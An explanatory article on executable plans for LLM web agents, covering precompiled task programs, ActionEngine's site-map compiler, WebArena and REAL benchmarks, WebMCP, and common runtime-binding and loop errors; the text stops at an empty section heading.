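# Reliability and safety of executable plans written by language models for web agents

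## What is an executable plan for a web agent?

A web agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on websites for a person, such as comparing products, posting on a forum or changing account settings. Most web agents ask the model for one action at a time. In 2026 several research groups described an alternative, in which the model first writes a program for the whole task and ordinary software then runs it on the website. An executable plan is a program of this kind, written for one task, with its possible actions and branches fixed before it runs.

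Suppose the task is "find the cheapest headphones with at least four stars and put them in the cart". A step-by-step agent works through it in a loop. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reduce the loop to four repeated lines, roughly these:

```
while not finished:
    page = observe()
    action = model(task, history, page)
    perform(action)
    history.append((page, action))
```

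The agent reads the shop's front page, sends it to the model with the task, and gets back an instruction to type "headphones" into the search box. It types, reads the results, and sends those to the model, which may then tell it to click "sort by price". This continues until the model marks the task as finished. This is called the ReAct loop, short for reasoning and acting. The model chooses each action from the current page and the history, so it doesn't need to see the add-to-cart button until the agent has opened the product.

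An executable plan for the same task could look like this:

```
products = search_products("headphones")
good = [p for p in products
        if p.rating is not None and p.rating >= 4]
if good:
    cheapest = min(good, key=lambda p: p.price)
    add_to_cart(cheapest.id)
else:
    report("No headphones with four stars or more")
```

The model can write all of this before anything opens the shop's website. Only two lines, the calls to `search_products` and `add_to_cart`, interact with the website. Both call operations, which are named actions on a website with stated inputs, outputs and effects. The rest is ordinary Python that filters a list and picks the lowest price, and it needs no model to run.

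The program could also choose the wrong product. A shop's search for "headphones" will probably return cases and cables too, and the cheapest well-rated result may be a cable. A step-by-step agent could notice this. Piet and colleagues class a very similar task (finding the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200) as one that plain code can handle, but they assume a complete and well-described set of operations for the shop, which might, for instance, let the program specify a product category. Without such operations, the program can include a call to a model that judges each product title but cannot choose actions.

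### How a program acts on a page

A browser represents a page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM), in which a form, for example, contains a text field and a button. Many agents read a smaller version, the accessibility tree, which keeps the elements that matter for using the page and gives each one's role, text and properties. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of test websites, puts a number in front of each element, so that a model that reads `[1582] Add to Cart` can answer `click [1582]`. The software generates these numbers as it walks through the tree of the current page, so they are not available when a program is written in advance.

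It uses a locator instead, an expression that describes how to find the element. Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *ActionEngine*, a system that compiles tasks into programs, store this one for the posts in a forum:

```
locator("nav.submission__nav").nth(k)
```

It collects the navigation blocks of the class `submission__nav` and takes number *k*, counting from zero. The program uses a browser automation library to open a page, find an element by its locator, click it, type into it or read its text. Playwright and Selenium are the libraries that come up most here.

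The control flow of an executable plan is which instructions run and in what order, and its data flow is which values pass between them. In the headphones program, the control flow is search, filter, then one of two branches. The data flow takes the list of products into the filter and the identifier of the cheapest product into `add_to_cart`. The live page supplies the prices and ratings, which determine which product goes into the cart and which of the two branches runs, but cannot create a third branch. Piet and colleagues want to separate control flow from data flow chiefly to defend against prompt injection, text that someone plants on a page to make the model follow their instructions instead of the user's.

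Types also help catch ordinary programming mistakes. A type states what kind of value something is, such as a number, a text or a list of products. If the rating reaches the program as the text "4.5 out of 5", Python cannot compare it with the number 4 and the program stops. If the price reaches it as text, Python compares prices character by character and places "$100" before "$20", so the wrong headphones go into the cart without any error. If an operation declares its output types, a checker can find both mistakes before the run. The declaration has to be informative, though, because, as Piet and colleagues point out, knowing that a field holds text does not show whether it is a price, an account identifier or prose written by a stranger.

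### How much a plan fixes in advance

People use the word "plan" for several quite different things, and they commit the agent to very different degrees.

| Form of plan | Fixed before the run | Left to the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan in prose | Subgoals and their order | Every click and keystroke |
| Code for one step at a time | Nothing past the current step | Each further step, after a look at the new page |
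| Full program over clicks | The clicks, the branches and the locators | The values on the page, and what each click turns out to do |
| Full program over named operations | The operations and the branches | The values on the page |

A prose plan for the headphones might read "search, filter by rating, add the cheapest". In Plan-and-Act, a system that Piet and colleagues discuss, one model writes such a plan and a second model turns it into concrete actions as it reads the HTML of the current page. The second model still picks the clicks, and nothing forces it to follow the plan.

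A model that writes code one step at a time can do a lot in each step. Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, gave agents access to websites' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs request data without going through the pages made for people. One task was to count a certain user's commits, or saved changes, to a software project. The agent that browsed logged in, opened the project, scrolled down a long list, ran out of its 15 steps and reported zero. The agent with the API completed the task with three lines of Python that fetched the list and counted the matching entries. On a longer task, the model would still work step by step, reading the output of one piece of code before writing the next, but each step would do more.

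A full program over clicks fixes every action before the run starts. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, call an agent "full-plan-in-advance" if it generates the entire series of actions from start to goal and then follows it. They knew of no established web agent that worked strictly in this way, so they built one. If a page differs from what the agent expected when it planned, the run fails or the agent has to make a new plan. Such a program is also hard to check before it runs, because the reviewer sees a list of clicks and has to guess what they will do. Piet and colleagues note that the effect of a click depends on the page. The same spot on the screen may hold a link to a product on one page and a button that places an order or deletes something on another.

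A named operation has a meaning defined in advance. In the forum of Zhong and colleagues, `SortPostsByNew` stands for two clicks, one to open the sorting menu and one to pick "new". In *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (Winston, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model likewise builds its programs from tools such as `list_restaurants` and `add_to_cart` rather than from `click` and `type`. However, a person or other software first has to write the operations for each website, and how far `add_to_cart` can be trusted depends on the clicks it performs.

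A program counts as an executable plan here only if someone can list every possible action before the run. The step-by-step loop is a program, but it doesn't meet this condition. Its control flow never changes, but the line `perform(action)` carries out whatever the model has just returned, so the agent can take any action its tools allow. Piet and colleagues make the same point about generated programs, noting that a program that may start further agents and execute their output recreates the ReAct loop.

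### Recorded scripts and WebAgent

Programs that operate websites are much older than web agents built on language models. As an example of automation by static script, Winston and colleagues cite Ringer, a 2016 tool by Barman and colleagues that records a person's actions in the browser and replays them. Scripts of that generation repeated a fixed routine, and Shahnovsky and Dror write that the slightest change in a site's layout would break them.

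In 2023 language models began to write the scripts. In *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis*, Gur, Furuta and colleagues (2023) split the work between two models. A smaller one, which they had trained on web pages, read the current page, chose the next sub-instruction (for an apartment search, "type in 7500 into max rent") and picked out the relevant snippets of HTML. A larger one, with 540 billion parameters, turned these into Python code for Selenium that carried out only that step. After the code ran, the two models repeated the process on the resulting page.

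Gur and colleagues also tested planning without feedback from the pages. The system used the same snippets, but the large model wrote the sub-instructions by prompting alone. It succeeded on 0%, 25% and 15% of tasks on real-estate, social-media and map websites, respectively, while the full WebAgent succeeded on 65%, 70% and 80%. They concluded that planning should respond to each new page. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because WebAgent's smaller model had also been trained on scripted runs of such tasks. The result is also limited to 2023 models and to plans made without a map of the website. Later systems such as ActionEngine supply such a map.

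### WebArena and REAL

Most of the evidence on executable plans comes from tests on copies of websites. Zhong and colleagues use WebArena, while Winston and colleagues use both WebArena and a newer benchmark, REAL.

WebArena contains a shop with about 90,000 products, an online store's administration panel, a Reddit-like forum, a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, a map of the north-eastern United States and an offline Wikipedia. Zhou and colleagues built these from open-source software and filled them largely with data from real sites. Each site runs in a container, a self-contained package that a tester can delete and restart from its original state.

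Scoring depends on the task. For a question, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with a reference. Some answers must match it exactly, some must contain certain phrases, and for others a language model judges whether the meaning is the same. For a task that changes something, a script inspects the website afterwards. If the task is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the script finds the latest post, checks that it is in the `nyc` forum and looks for the words "a car in NYC". An agent that posted the question twice would pass, since the script checks only the latest post. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right answer to those is "N/A". Five computer science students completed 78% of a sample of 170 tasks.

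Zhou and colleagues count 812 tasks, which they made from 241 templates. Piet and colleagues count 860, almost certainly because they counted cross-site tasks twice. *SkillAny* (2026) counts 764 single-site tasks, which leaves 48 that span several sites. Piet and colleagues' site-by-site counts exceed the single-site counts by 96 in total, which is twice 48. Their table lists 23 tasks for Wikipedia, and *Web$hell* (2026) also reports 23 tasks that need Wikipedia, all of them cross-site because Wikipedia has no single-site tasks. The benchmark therefore has 812 tasks, and any percentage of 860 gives the cross-site ones double weight.

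Scores on "WebArena" do not always refer to the same test. Zhong and colleagues use 655 tasks from four of the sites. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), WebArena-Verified keeps the setting but adds audited tasks and reference answers, along with deterministic evaluators. WebArena-Lite is a subset of 165 tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a human review of all 165, which found a consistent gap between the automatic scores and what the agents had done. A difference of a few points between two systems therefore means little unless both were tested on the same tasks with the same evaluator.

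*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is a benchmark of 112 tasks on replicas of 11 well-known consumer sites, such as Omnizon for Amazon, GoMail for Gmail and DashDish for the delivery service DoorDash. The replicas are on public servers, so nobody has to install them, and each keeps its state in local storage, which is data a website saves in the user's browser. For a task that changes something, the evaluator compares local storage before and after the run and requires the differences to match the expected changes exactly. For a question, a language model grades the answer against a rubric. Some tasks require both checks. *WAREX* (2025) relied on REAL's model judge, describing it as more accurate than the exact check. AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*, the toolkit that runs the tests, now includes two versions of the task set and uses the first by default, so a REAL score needs to be reported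 with its version.

Neither benchmark uses live websites. Zhou and colleagues chose copies so that CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated visitors) and changing content would not spoil comparisons between agents. Garg and colleagues removed CAPTCHAs and logins and froze prices, stock and the clock. These choices are sensible for research, but they also make the tasks easier for a program written in advance. On a real shopping site, such a program would have to cope with a product that sells out or a page that changed last week. REAL partly addresses this by letting testers switch on slow responses and certain errors, such as a ride request that fails to find a driver.

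## How does a task become a program that runs on a website?

Most websites offer no ready-made operations such as `search_products` and `add_to_cart`, so a system has to do much of the work before it receives a task. ActionEngine, which Zhong and colleagues built at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, explores a website once and stores what it finds as a map. For each later task, a model uses the map to write a program, and ordinary software turns that program into browser calls.

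### The map of a website

The map is a state-machine graph, M = (S, O, T). S is a set of states, which are kinds of page, and O is a set of operations. The transition function, T: S × O → S, gives the state the browser will be in after an operation. On WebArena's forum, for example, T(ForumPage, GoToKthPost) = PostDetailPage. An operation that only reads, such as ReadPosts, keeps the browser in ForumPage.

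ActionEngine's graph of a website has one node for each page template. A node for every page would make the graph too large to plan with on a site like Amazon, which has billions of product pages. The pages of the forums "AskReddit" and "wallstreetbets" hold different posts but share a layout, so a single node, ForumPage, represents both.

To recognise a template, the crawler divides a page into atoms. An atom is a group of elements that appear either all together or not at all, such as a search field and its button. Static atoms, like the navigation bar, are the same wherever they appear. A dynamic atom works more like a type in a programming language: `PostDetails` describes what any post in a list looks like, and a page may contain any number of posts. The template of ForumPage is the set

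{Navigation, TypeSelection, Filter, ForumName, List[PostDetails]}

and a forum with three posts matches it as well as a forum with three thousand. An earlier version of the paper put the whole forum at about 20 to 30 states and 100 to 150 transitions.

A template identifies the kind of page that is open but omits much of what the page currently shows. One WebArena task is to count the successful orders in each month from May to December 2022. ActionEngine's program loops over the eight months, each time filtering the store's order table by status and date, reading the record count and resetting the filters. The filtered and unfiltered tables probably have the same template, so the graph would not show that a reset was missing. The information that filters persist has to come from the descriptions of the operations.

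The transition function also allows only one destination for each pair of state and operation. In a real online shop, "Add to Cart" may open the cart for one product and ask for a size for another. The graph can represent this only if the two products have different templates.

### Building the map

The crawler is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with tools for controlling a browser through Playwright. It works in four phases.

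To discover the site's states, a crawler first explores it depth-first from the home page, following one chain of links to the end before returning to try another. It follows every navigation link but opens only a sample of the links to individual items, such as posts or products. It also presses buttons that reveal hidden forms. Sampling keeps the crawl finite, though it can miss a layout that only a few products use.

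The crawler then defines the operations. Each one gets a start state, an end state and a locator, and a reading operation also gets an output format. The entry for opening a post looks roughly like this:

```
name: GoToKthPost
description: "Navigate to the Kth post on the current forum page ..."
src_state: ForumPage
dst_state: PostDetailPage
input: k
action: PostDetails.PostLink.click
```

The crawler records the operations the interface offers and adds none for particular tasks. If a post has a clickable title, a clickable thumbnail and a "Read More" link, the map contains three operations with the same destination. Zhong and colleagues adopted this rule to avoid tailoring the map to the benchmark.

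A script checks whether this phase is finished. It visits every page it can reach and lists the elements that a user could click or read. It then reports each element that has no operation and each operation whose locator finds nothing. The crawler fixes these problems and reruns the script until it reports none.

In the third phase, the crawler adds detail to the descriptions by testing the live site. These tests might show that a search needs an exact match, that a list shows the oldest items first, or that a menu accepts only certain options. The model that later writes the programs relies on these descriptions alone. If the description of a reading operation omits the fact that comments continue on a second page, a program that counts comments will probably count only the first page and report the result without raising an error.

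In the last phase, validation, the crawler checks that every locator still finds an element, runs the reading operations and compares their output with the declared format. Describing the implementation, Zhong and colleagues write that this phase executes every operation on the live site. This does no harm on WebArena, where the copies of websites can be reset. In a real shop it would include placing an order, so the crawler would need a test account or would have to leave the riskiest operations untested.

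The crawl took between 36 and 260 minutes per site and cost between $11.6 and $37.2. These figures are rough, because an appendix lists GitLab at about $5, below the cheapest site in the main table. If a crawl costs C and each program then saves s compared with a step-by-step agent, the crawl pays for itself after C/s tasks. Zhong and colleagues put this point at 39 to 101 tasks, depending on the site. A person who gave the agent two tasks a week on one website would need between five months and a year to reach it, and the website's layout would have to stay the same during that time. A company whose customers share one map would recover the cost much sooner, although customers with different permissions may see different pages.

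### From request to sketch

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find how many comments by the author of the latest post on a forum called Showerthoughts have more downvotes than upvotes. A person would open the forum, sort the posts by date, click the name of the first post's author, open the list of their comments and count those with negative scores.

ActionEngine sends the model the question, some rules for writing code and a list of operations. The list gives each operation's ID number, name, description, inputs and outputs, but leaves out the clicks and locators used to perform it. If the site has more than 300 operations, a smaller model call first picks the relevant states, typically three to six, from their names and descriptions. A large site therefore needs two calls before the run.

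The model answers with a sketch, a Python program that has named operations in place of clicks. For the Showerthoughts question it could look like this, with some of the operation names made up for illustration:

```
OP: GoToForums()
forums = OP: ReadForums()
i = find_index(forums, "Showerthoughts")
OP: GoToKthForum(@k=@i)
OP: SortPostsByNew()
OP: GoToKthPostAuthor(@k=0)

negative = 0
while True:
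    votes = OP: ReadCommentVotes()
    negative += sum(int(v) < 0 for v in votes)
    if OP: GoToNextPageOfComments() == "0":   # no further page
        break
return negative
```

A complete sketch would also page through the forum list until it found Showerthoughts. The model writes `find_index` in ordinary Python along with the rest of the program, and the @ sign marks an input whose value may not be known until the program runs. Nothing in this program requires judgement, but for a task that does, such as finding the posts that recommend a single book, the sketch can include a function that sends the text of the posts to a model and receives a list of matches.

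The program calls `int` because ReadCommentVotes returns text. ActionEngine does not strictly type inputs and outputs, so the model works out how to parse them from the description and a sample of the output. For ReadPosts, the output is one block of text per post, with the title, author, date, number of comments and number of votes on separate lines. Zhong and colleagues report that the model does this reliably. Piet and colleagues call for stricter typing, in which the interface declares the type of each field and the runtime checks each response against the declaration.

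They also propose a longer writing process, in which the compiler is an agent that searches the documentation, drafts the program, tests it against simulated responses and revises it as often as necessary. This requires more model calls before the run, but the program is still complete before any text from the live website reaches the model.

### From sketch to browser calls

The Showerthoughts sketch has a gap. GoToKthPostAuthor ends on the author's profile, while ReadCommentVotes starts on a separate page that lists the author's comments. A component called the linker finds such gaps. It compares the end state of each operation with the start state of the next and, where they differ, looks for a path between them with a breadth-first search. This search tries every path of one operation, then every path of two, and so on, which means that the first path it finds is also a shortest one.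 Here a single operation is enough:

```
OP: GoToKthPostAuthor(@k=0)      # ForumPage -> UserPage
OP: GoToUserComments()           # UserPage -> UserCommentsPage (added)
votes = OP: ReadCommentVotes()   # stays on UserCommentsPage
```

Loops need an extra check because each round must end in the state where the next one starts. The loop over comments passes, since the second page of comments has the same template as the first. In the task about book recommendations, the program opens a post from the forum's list, reads it and must return to the list before opening another. Otherwise, the second round would look for a list of posts on the page of a single post.

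Zhong and colleagues describe two ways that gaps are repaired. In the main text, the linker inserts the missing navigation itself, as above. In an appendix, the linker reports the gap to the model, which then edits that part of the sketch. The difference did not affect their results, because Claude Opus 4.6 never wrote a disconnected sketch and the linker only had to confirm that there were no gaps.

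With a weaker model, it would matter which of the two the system does. A graph search can add a missing click on a "Comments" tab, which needs no further information, but if the missing step is GoToKthPost, the search has no way to determine which post the user meant. The search also has to avoid operations that change something on the site. Deleting a post may lead back to the forum in one step, so a search that only counts steps would rank it equal to the back button.

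Once the sketch is connected, the compiler replaces each operation with the browser calls stored in the map. For the middle of the Showerthoughts program, the result is roughly this, with capitals standing for longer locators:

```
page.locator("article").nth(i).click()       # GoToKthForum
page.locator("#sort").click()                # SortPostsByNew
page.locator("#new").click()
page.locator(AUTHOR_LINK).nth(0).click()     # GoToKthPostAuthor
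page.locator(COMMENTS_TAB).click()           # GoToUserComments
votes = page.locator(VOTES).all_inner_texts()
```

The compiler also arranges the program as a control-flow graph, in which each node is a piece of code and each edge leads to a piece that may run next. ActionEngine gives every browser action its own node, whereas compilers usually put a run of consecutive instructions into one. The executor runs the graph node by node. It performs a click, reads the votes and stores them, adds up the negative ones, and repeats the loop if there is another page. If a click fails, the executor can identify which one and pass its node to a repair component.

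### Operations that the website provides

A crawler reconstructs from the outside what the website's developers already know and could publish instead. Many sites have an API, usually a REST API, in which each call goes to a web address, but these APIs rarely cover everything a person can do on the site.

Piet and colleagues measured this for WebArena's forum, which runs on software called Postmill. Postmill has 16 such calls, enough for only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. They judged that with a complete interface, someone could write a program in advance for all 129. GitLab has hundreds of calls, which cover a much larger share of its tasks, but users still have to go to the website to generate a token for its RSS news feed. These figures come from reading the tasks and the documentation rather than from running an agent, so a real agent could still fail some of the covered tasks.

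Google and Microsoft are developing WebMCP, a proposed web standard that would let websites offer operations made for agents. It is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide to the proposal, describes how it works. A page registers one of its own JavaScript functions as a tool, with a name, a description and a schema (a formal list of the inputs the function expects). An agent asks the browser for the current tools and requests a call. The browser then runs the function inside the page, where the user is already logged in. According to Chrome (2026), a site can also turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool by adding a few annotations.

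As of October 2026, browser support for WebMCP is still experimental. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) schedules an origin trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156 and lists version 157 as the estimated release. In an origin trial, websites register to use an unfinished feature with their ordinary visitors. Edge has its own trial, which Microsoft's *WebMCP* lists as ending on November 17, 2026. The WebKit team, which develops Safari's engine, opposes the proposal. Mozilla supports the JavaScript version, according to Farolino (2026), who works on WebMCP at Google.

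Some companies are adopting WebMCP before the standard is finished. Southern (2026), in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products. It has been on by default in all Shopify stores since August 5, according to Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP*, which also names ChatGPT and Codex as the only consumer agents that support it natively.

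Such tools are clearly convenient for step-by-step agents. Farolino, arguing for his own proposal, cites tests by independent developers in which agents worked four to five times faster with WebMCP than by clicking. The tools suit executable plans less well. Chrome lists as a limitation that an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it has any tools. Writing a program in advance requires knowing the tools first, so someone would have to visit the pages beforehand and save the list of tools they register.

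The program also depends on the format of what a tool returns. A step-by-step agent can read each result and decide what to do with it, but a line such as `min(good, key=lambda p: p.price)` fails if the items have no `price` field. Chrome mentions schemas for inputs and expected outputs, whereas *WebMCP* describes one only for the input.

hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes a more basic objection from WebKit's developers, who would rather improve the labels in ordinary HTML. This would also help people who use screen readers. The developers point out that the WebMCP specification itself offers "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." REST calls and crawled operations carry the same risk. The minutes in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), a review by the architecture group of the web's main standards body, contain similar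 doubts about WebMCP and worries about privacy. The group had not reached a formal position by early August.

### Wrappers that a developer builds

If a website offers no suitable interface, the agent's developer can write a set of functions for that site, usually called a wrapper or a client-side SDK. A function may perform a series of clicks in a browser, or it may send the same request that the page would have sent and parse the reply. The program calls the function the same way in either case. ActionEngine's map serves the same purpose, but a model wrote its functions.

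Unlike the forum's own interface, a wrapper can cover everything a person can do on the site. But the developer has to explore the site first, possibly with a logged-in account, and Piet and colleagues warn that every change to the pages may require expensive maintenance. If a model writes the wrapper, someone also has to check it, since hostile text on the explored pages could end up in the functions.

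The model also has trouble finding the right operation in a large interface. A single site may have thousands of operations, and their full descriptions, or schemas, can exceed what a model can take in at once. Piet and colleagues had the compiler first search a list of names and short summaries, then load the full schemas of the few operations it had chosen. ActionEngine's preselection of states follows the same idea. Piet and colleagues also tried GraphQL, a language in which a program can ask for nested data in a single query. The compiler did worse with it and struggled to write working programs, because the nesting obscured each operation's parameters and return types.

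A program that calls the right operation can still fail if the documentation leaves out a local convention. In WebArena's shop, the search function expects percent signs between words instead of spaces, and product identifiers have six characters. The forum requires a special header, `X-Experimental-API`, with every request. GitLab identifies a project by its owner and name, in the form `namespace/repo`. A step-by-step agent that gets an error or an empty result can try something else, but a program has only the alternatives its author thought of. For this reason, ActionEngine spends a whole phase of the crawl on descriptions.

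### How much should one operation do?

The designer of an interface also has to decide how much each operation does. At one extreme, each operation performs one click. Such operations cover almost everything on a site and can be combined freely. But the model has to rebuild every workflow from small steps, and the program depends on many locators, each of which can break when the page changes.

Larger operations hide these details. If the forum had a function `read_user_comments(user)` that returned all of a person's comments with their scores, the Showerthoughts program would no longer need the "Comments" tab or the loop over pages, and the linker would have no gap to close. If the forum rearranged its profiles, the developer would repair one function, and programs that call it could stay as they are.

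An operation can also be too large. Piet and colleagues give the example of a checkout:

```
checkout(cart)

checkout(cart, address=home, shipping="standard",
         payment="card ending in 4417")
```

The first version is shorter, but it hides the developer's choices of shipping speed and payment card from both the user and anyone checking the program. The second version puts these choices in the program, where someone can read them before it runs. Piet and colleagues want operations that programs can combine, with explicit preconditions and effects. They regard providing these while keeping the code maintainable as an open research problem.

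ActionEngine uses relatively small operations. Each may consist of several clicks, but it starts on one page template and crosses at most one transition. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the system could later store frequent sequences, such as logging in and opening the settings, as single operations. The model would then not have to plan the same steps again, but a stored sequence would still fail whenever one of its locators stopped working.

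Even with better operations, the model cannot settle every choice in advance. A shop may show delivery options and prices only after the program enters the address, and "standard" may not be among them. The program then has to choose from a list that had not yet appeared when the model wrote the program.

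## How do values found at run time enter a fixed program?

When the model cannot yet see the delivery options, it can write a rule for choosing one, such as "the cheapest option that arrives within three days", and name the result. The name gets its value when the options appear on the page. Programmers call this runtime binding.

Zhong and colleagues mention a task in which the program has to work out which of several commenters manages a website. In ActionEngine's notation, with made-up operation names, part of such a program could look like this:

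```
comments = OP: ReadComments()
name = find_manager(comments)
OP: GoToUserProfile(@username=@name)
```

The executor runs the first line in the browser and gets back a list of texts. It saves the list as `comments` in the execution context, a record of the values the program has produced so far. The function `find_manager` then runs outside the browser. It takes the list and returns a name such as "maria_k", which the executor saves as `name`. The @ sign marks `@username` as a symbolic input. When the executor reaches the last line, it looks up `name` in the context, puts "maria_k" into the stored browser call and performs the click.

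*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillCache, a system that turns the log of one completed agent run into programs for later runs. Each program declares which named values it reads and sets, and a file keeps all known values between steps. Before accepting the programs, the system confirms that each value has only one source, which runs before any program that reads the value. This check rejects a program that uses `name` before anything has set it, but not one that sets `name` to the wrong person.

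As in the headphones program, the branches are fixed and the data selects one of them. For the delivery options, the code might be:

```
fast = [o for o in options if o.days <= 3]
if not fast:
    report("Nothing arrives within three days")
elif min(o.price for o in fast) > 10:
    ask_user(fast)
else:
    select_delivery(min(fast, key=lambda o: o.price).id)
```

Fixing the branches limits the kinds of action a program can take, but not the values it uses. A wrong name in `GoToUserProfile` only opens the wrong page, but in an operation like `send_payment(to=name)` it could send money to the wrong person.

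### A program that looks for a forum

Zhong and colleagues illustrate symbolic inputs with a program for the task of finding, among the top ten posts in the "books" forum, those that recommend a single book. They simplified the listing for print. After reading the first page of the forum list, it continues like this:

```
idx = find_forum_index(forums_data, "books")
while idx is None:
    has_next = OP: GoToNextPageOfForums()
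    if has_next == "0":
        break
    forums_data = OP: ReadForums()
    idx = find_forum_index(forums_data, "books")

OP: GoToKthForum(@k=@idx)
```

The function `find_forum_index` returns the forum's position on the current page, or `None` if it isn't there. If it returns `None`, the program goes to the next page and searches again. When it finds "books", the loop ends and the last line opens the forum.

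If the site has no forum called "books", `GoToNextPageOfForums` returns "0" on the last page of the list, and the program exits the loop with `idx` still set to `None`. The next line then uses `idx` as the position of a forum. Zhong and colleagues do not discuss this case in their commentary on the example, but it follows from the printed code. The full program may well have contained a check that they cut for brevity.

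One of ActionEngine's failed tasks was to open a thread in the forum "machine learning". The forum's name on the site is "MachineLearning", so an exact comparison found no match.

If the position is `None`, Playwright will probably find no matching element and stop with an error, which is a fairly good outcome because someone can see that the run failed. But many search functions return −1 instead of `None` when they find nothing, and Playwright treats element −1 as the last one. The program would then open the last forum on the page, read its posts and present them as posts about books.

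A type can force the model to write the missing branch. If `find_forum_index` declares its result as `int | None`, meaning a whole number or nothing, and `GoToKthForum` accepts only `int`, a type checker rejects the program until it deals with `None`:

```
if idx is None:
    return "There is no forum called 'books'"
OP: GoToKthForum(@k=@idx)
```

However, the checker only requires that the program handle the case, so it also accepts `idx = idx or 0`, which opens the first forum on the page. ActionEngine's loosely typed operations give a checker less information than this, although Zhong and colleagues call the compiled plan "type-safe".

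### How a binding goes wrong

The `None` in the forum program is a missing value. Such values are easy to handle if the operation marks them as missing. Suppose a shop hides the price of one product until the customer puts it in the cart, and the operation returns 0 for the price. A program that looks for the cheapest product will then choose this one. Piet and colleagues want the interface to distinguish a value that doesn't exist from an error in reading it, because a program can skip a product without a price but should try again if the price failed to load.

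A wrong type can also go unnoticed. `GoToNextPageOfForums` returns the text "0", and the program compares it with the text "0". If a developer changed the operation to return the number 0, the comparison would be false, but Python would raise no error. When searching for a forum that doesn't exist, the program would then never reach the `break` and would read the last page of the list repeatedly.

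Other errors involve a value of the right type that means something else:

```
set_quantity(item, row[2])    # row[2] holds the price
```

If a plan uses a product's price as the quantity, it orders 12 of a product that costs $12. Declaring separate types for prices and quantities would catch this error. But types would not have helped with the WebArena task "5 blue Cronus yoga pants arrived, update the stock", which Zhong and colleagues list among their failures. The 5 is a quantity, but it could be the number to add or the new total.

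Values can also end up in the wrong row. To add up the refunds for cancelled orders, ActionEngine read the columns of a table separately (order number, date, status and total) and then joined them row by row. This worked, and the step-by-step agent that Zhong and colleagues compared it with mixed up rows and columns on the same task. Still, joining separate lists is safe only if every row has an entry in every column. Suppose the page leaves out the total of order 102:

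```
ids    = [101, 102, 103]
totals = [20, 35]             # 35 belongs to order 103
list(zip(ids, totals))        # [(101, 20), (102, 35)]
```

Python's `zip` stops at the end of the shorter list, so order 102 gets the wrong total and order 103 disappears. `zip(ids, totals, strict=True)` raises an error instead. Reading each row as one record is safer, because two columns of equal length can still be misaligned if the table changes between the two reads.

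The last kind of error is to identify an item by its position in a list instead of its ID. Suppose a moderator's program reads a forum, finds that the third post is spam and deletes "post 3". If someone publishes a new post before the program deletes anything, every post moves down by one and the program deletes the wrong one. A program that keeps the post's ID number doesn't have this problem. ActionEngine's published operations mostly use positions, as in `GoToKthPost`. In the "books" program, the list could change each time the program returns from a post, so that it reads one post twice and misses another. WebArena would probably not reveal this error, since nobody else is posting or voting on the test copy.

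Ni and colleagues provide some evidence of how common such errors are, although their 87 tasks come from areas such as finance, office work and software engineering rather than websites. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs from a request and written instructions alone, without seeing the task carried out. Of the 84 tasks that finished in time, 32 had a program that visibly failed. On 10 others, a program returned a wrong answer without any error, and 9 of those tasks scored zero. They cite wrong guesses about run-time values as a cause, but their count of visible failures also includes missing software, timeouts and ordinary bugs.

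The programs became much more reliable when the model could read the log of a completed run and the system tested the programs by replaying that run. Across the two models tested, 11 program failures remained in 481 later runs. But these runs repeated the original request, so the values mostly had the same form as those in the log.

When Ni and colleagues changed the requests, they found three cases in which the model had copied a value from the original request into the program as a constant, so the program gave wrong answers to the new request. The replay had not revealed these errors because it used the original values. An executable plan that serves only one task can safely contain constants from the user's request, but it is safe to reuse only if they are turned back into variables.

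### Loops that depend on the page

The number of times a loop runs may be known when the model writes the program, as with the eight months in the task about successful orders. It may depend on the length of a list that the program has already read. Or the loop may continue until the website indicates that nothing is left, in which case no one can tell by inspecting the program how long it will run.

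The second half of the "books" program is of this last kind, with a condition that is slightly off:

```
post_details = []
while len(post_details) < 10:
    page_posts = OP: ReadPosts()
    for i in range(len(page_posts)):
        OP: GoToKthPost(@k=@i)
        ...                       # read the title, text and URL
        OP: GoBackToPreviousPage()
```

As printed, the loop never turns to the next page of posts, and it checks the length of the list only after it has read a whole page. What it collects therefore depends on how many posts the page happens to show:

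| Posts on the page | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | The ten posts |
| 25 | All 25, although the task asks about the top ten |
| 6 | The same six posts twice |
| 0 | The loop never ends |

Again, this may be an effect of the simplification. The forum in the example is large, so the page was presumably full and only the surplus posts would have mattered.

A limit on the number of rounds prevents endless loops. The loop over comments from the Showerthoughts program could have one:

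```
for page_number in range(50):
    votes = OP: ReadCommentVotes()
    negative += sum(int(v) < 0 for v in votes)
    if OP: GoToNextPageOfComments() == "0":
        break
else:
    report("Stopped after 50 pages, so the count is incomplete")
```

In Python, the `else` part of a loop runs only if no `break` ended the loop. Without this part, the program would return the count from the first 50 pages as if it were the full answer. The limit also doesn't help if the link to the next page stops working without raising an error, because the program would count the same page 50 times. To detect this, the program has to store the IDs of the comments it has counted and stop when a page contains nothing new.

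Step-by-step agents also get stuck in loops, but they usually have a step limit, and each step adds the cost of a model call, so someone will notice the charges. A program can repeat a loop thousands of times at almost no cost. If each round sends a message or places an order, the limit on rounds has to be much lower than 50.

### Asking a model for a value

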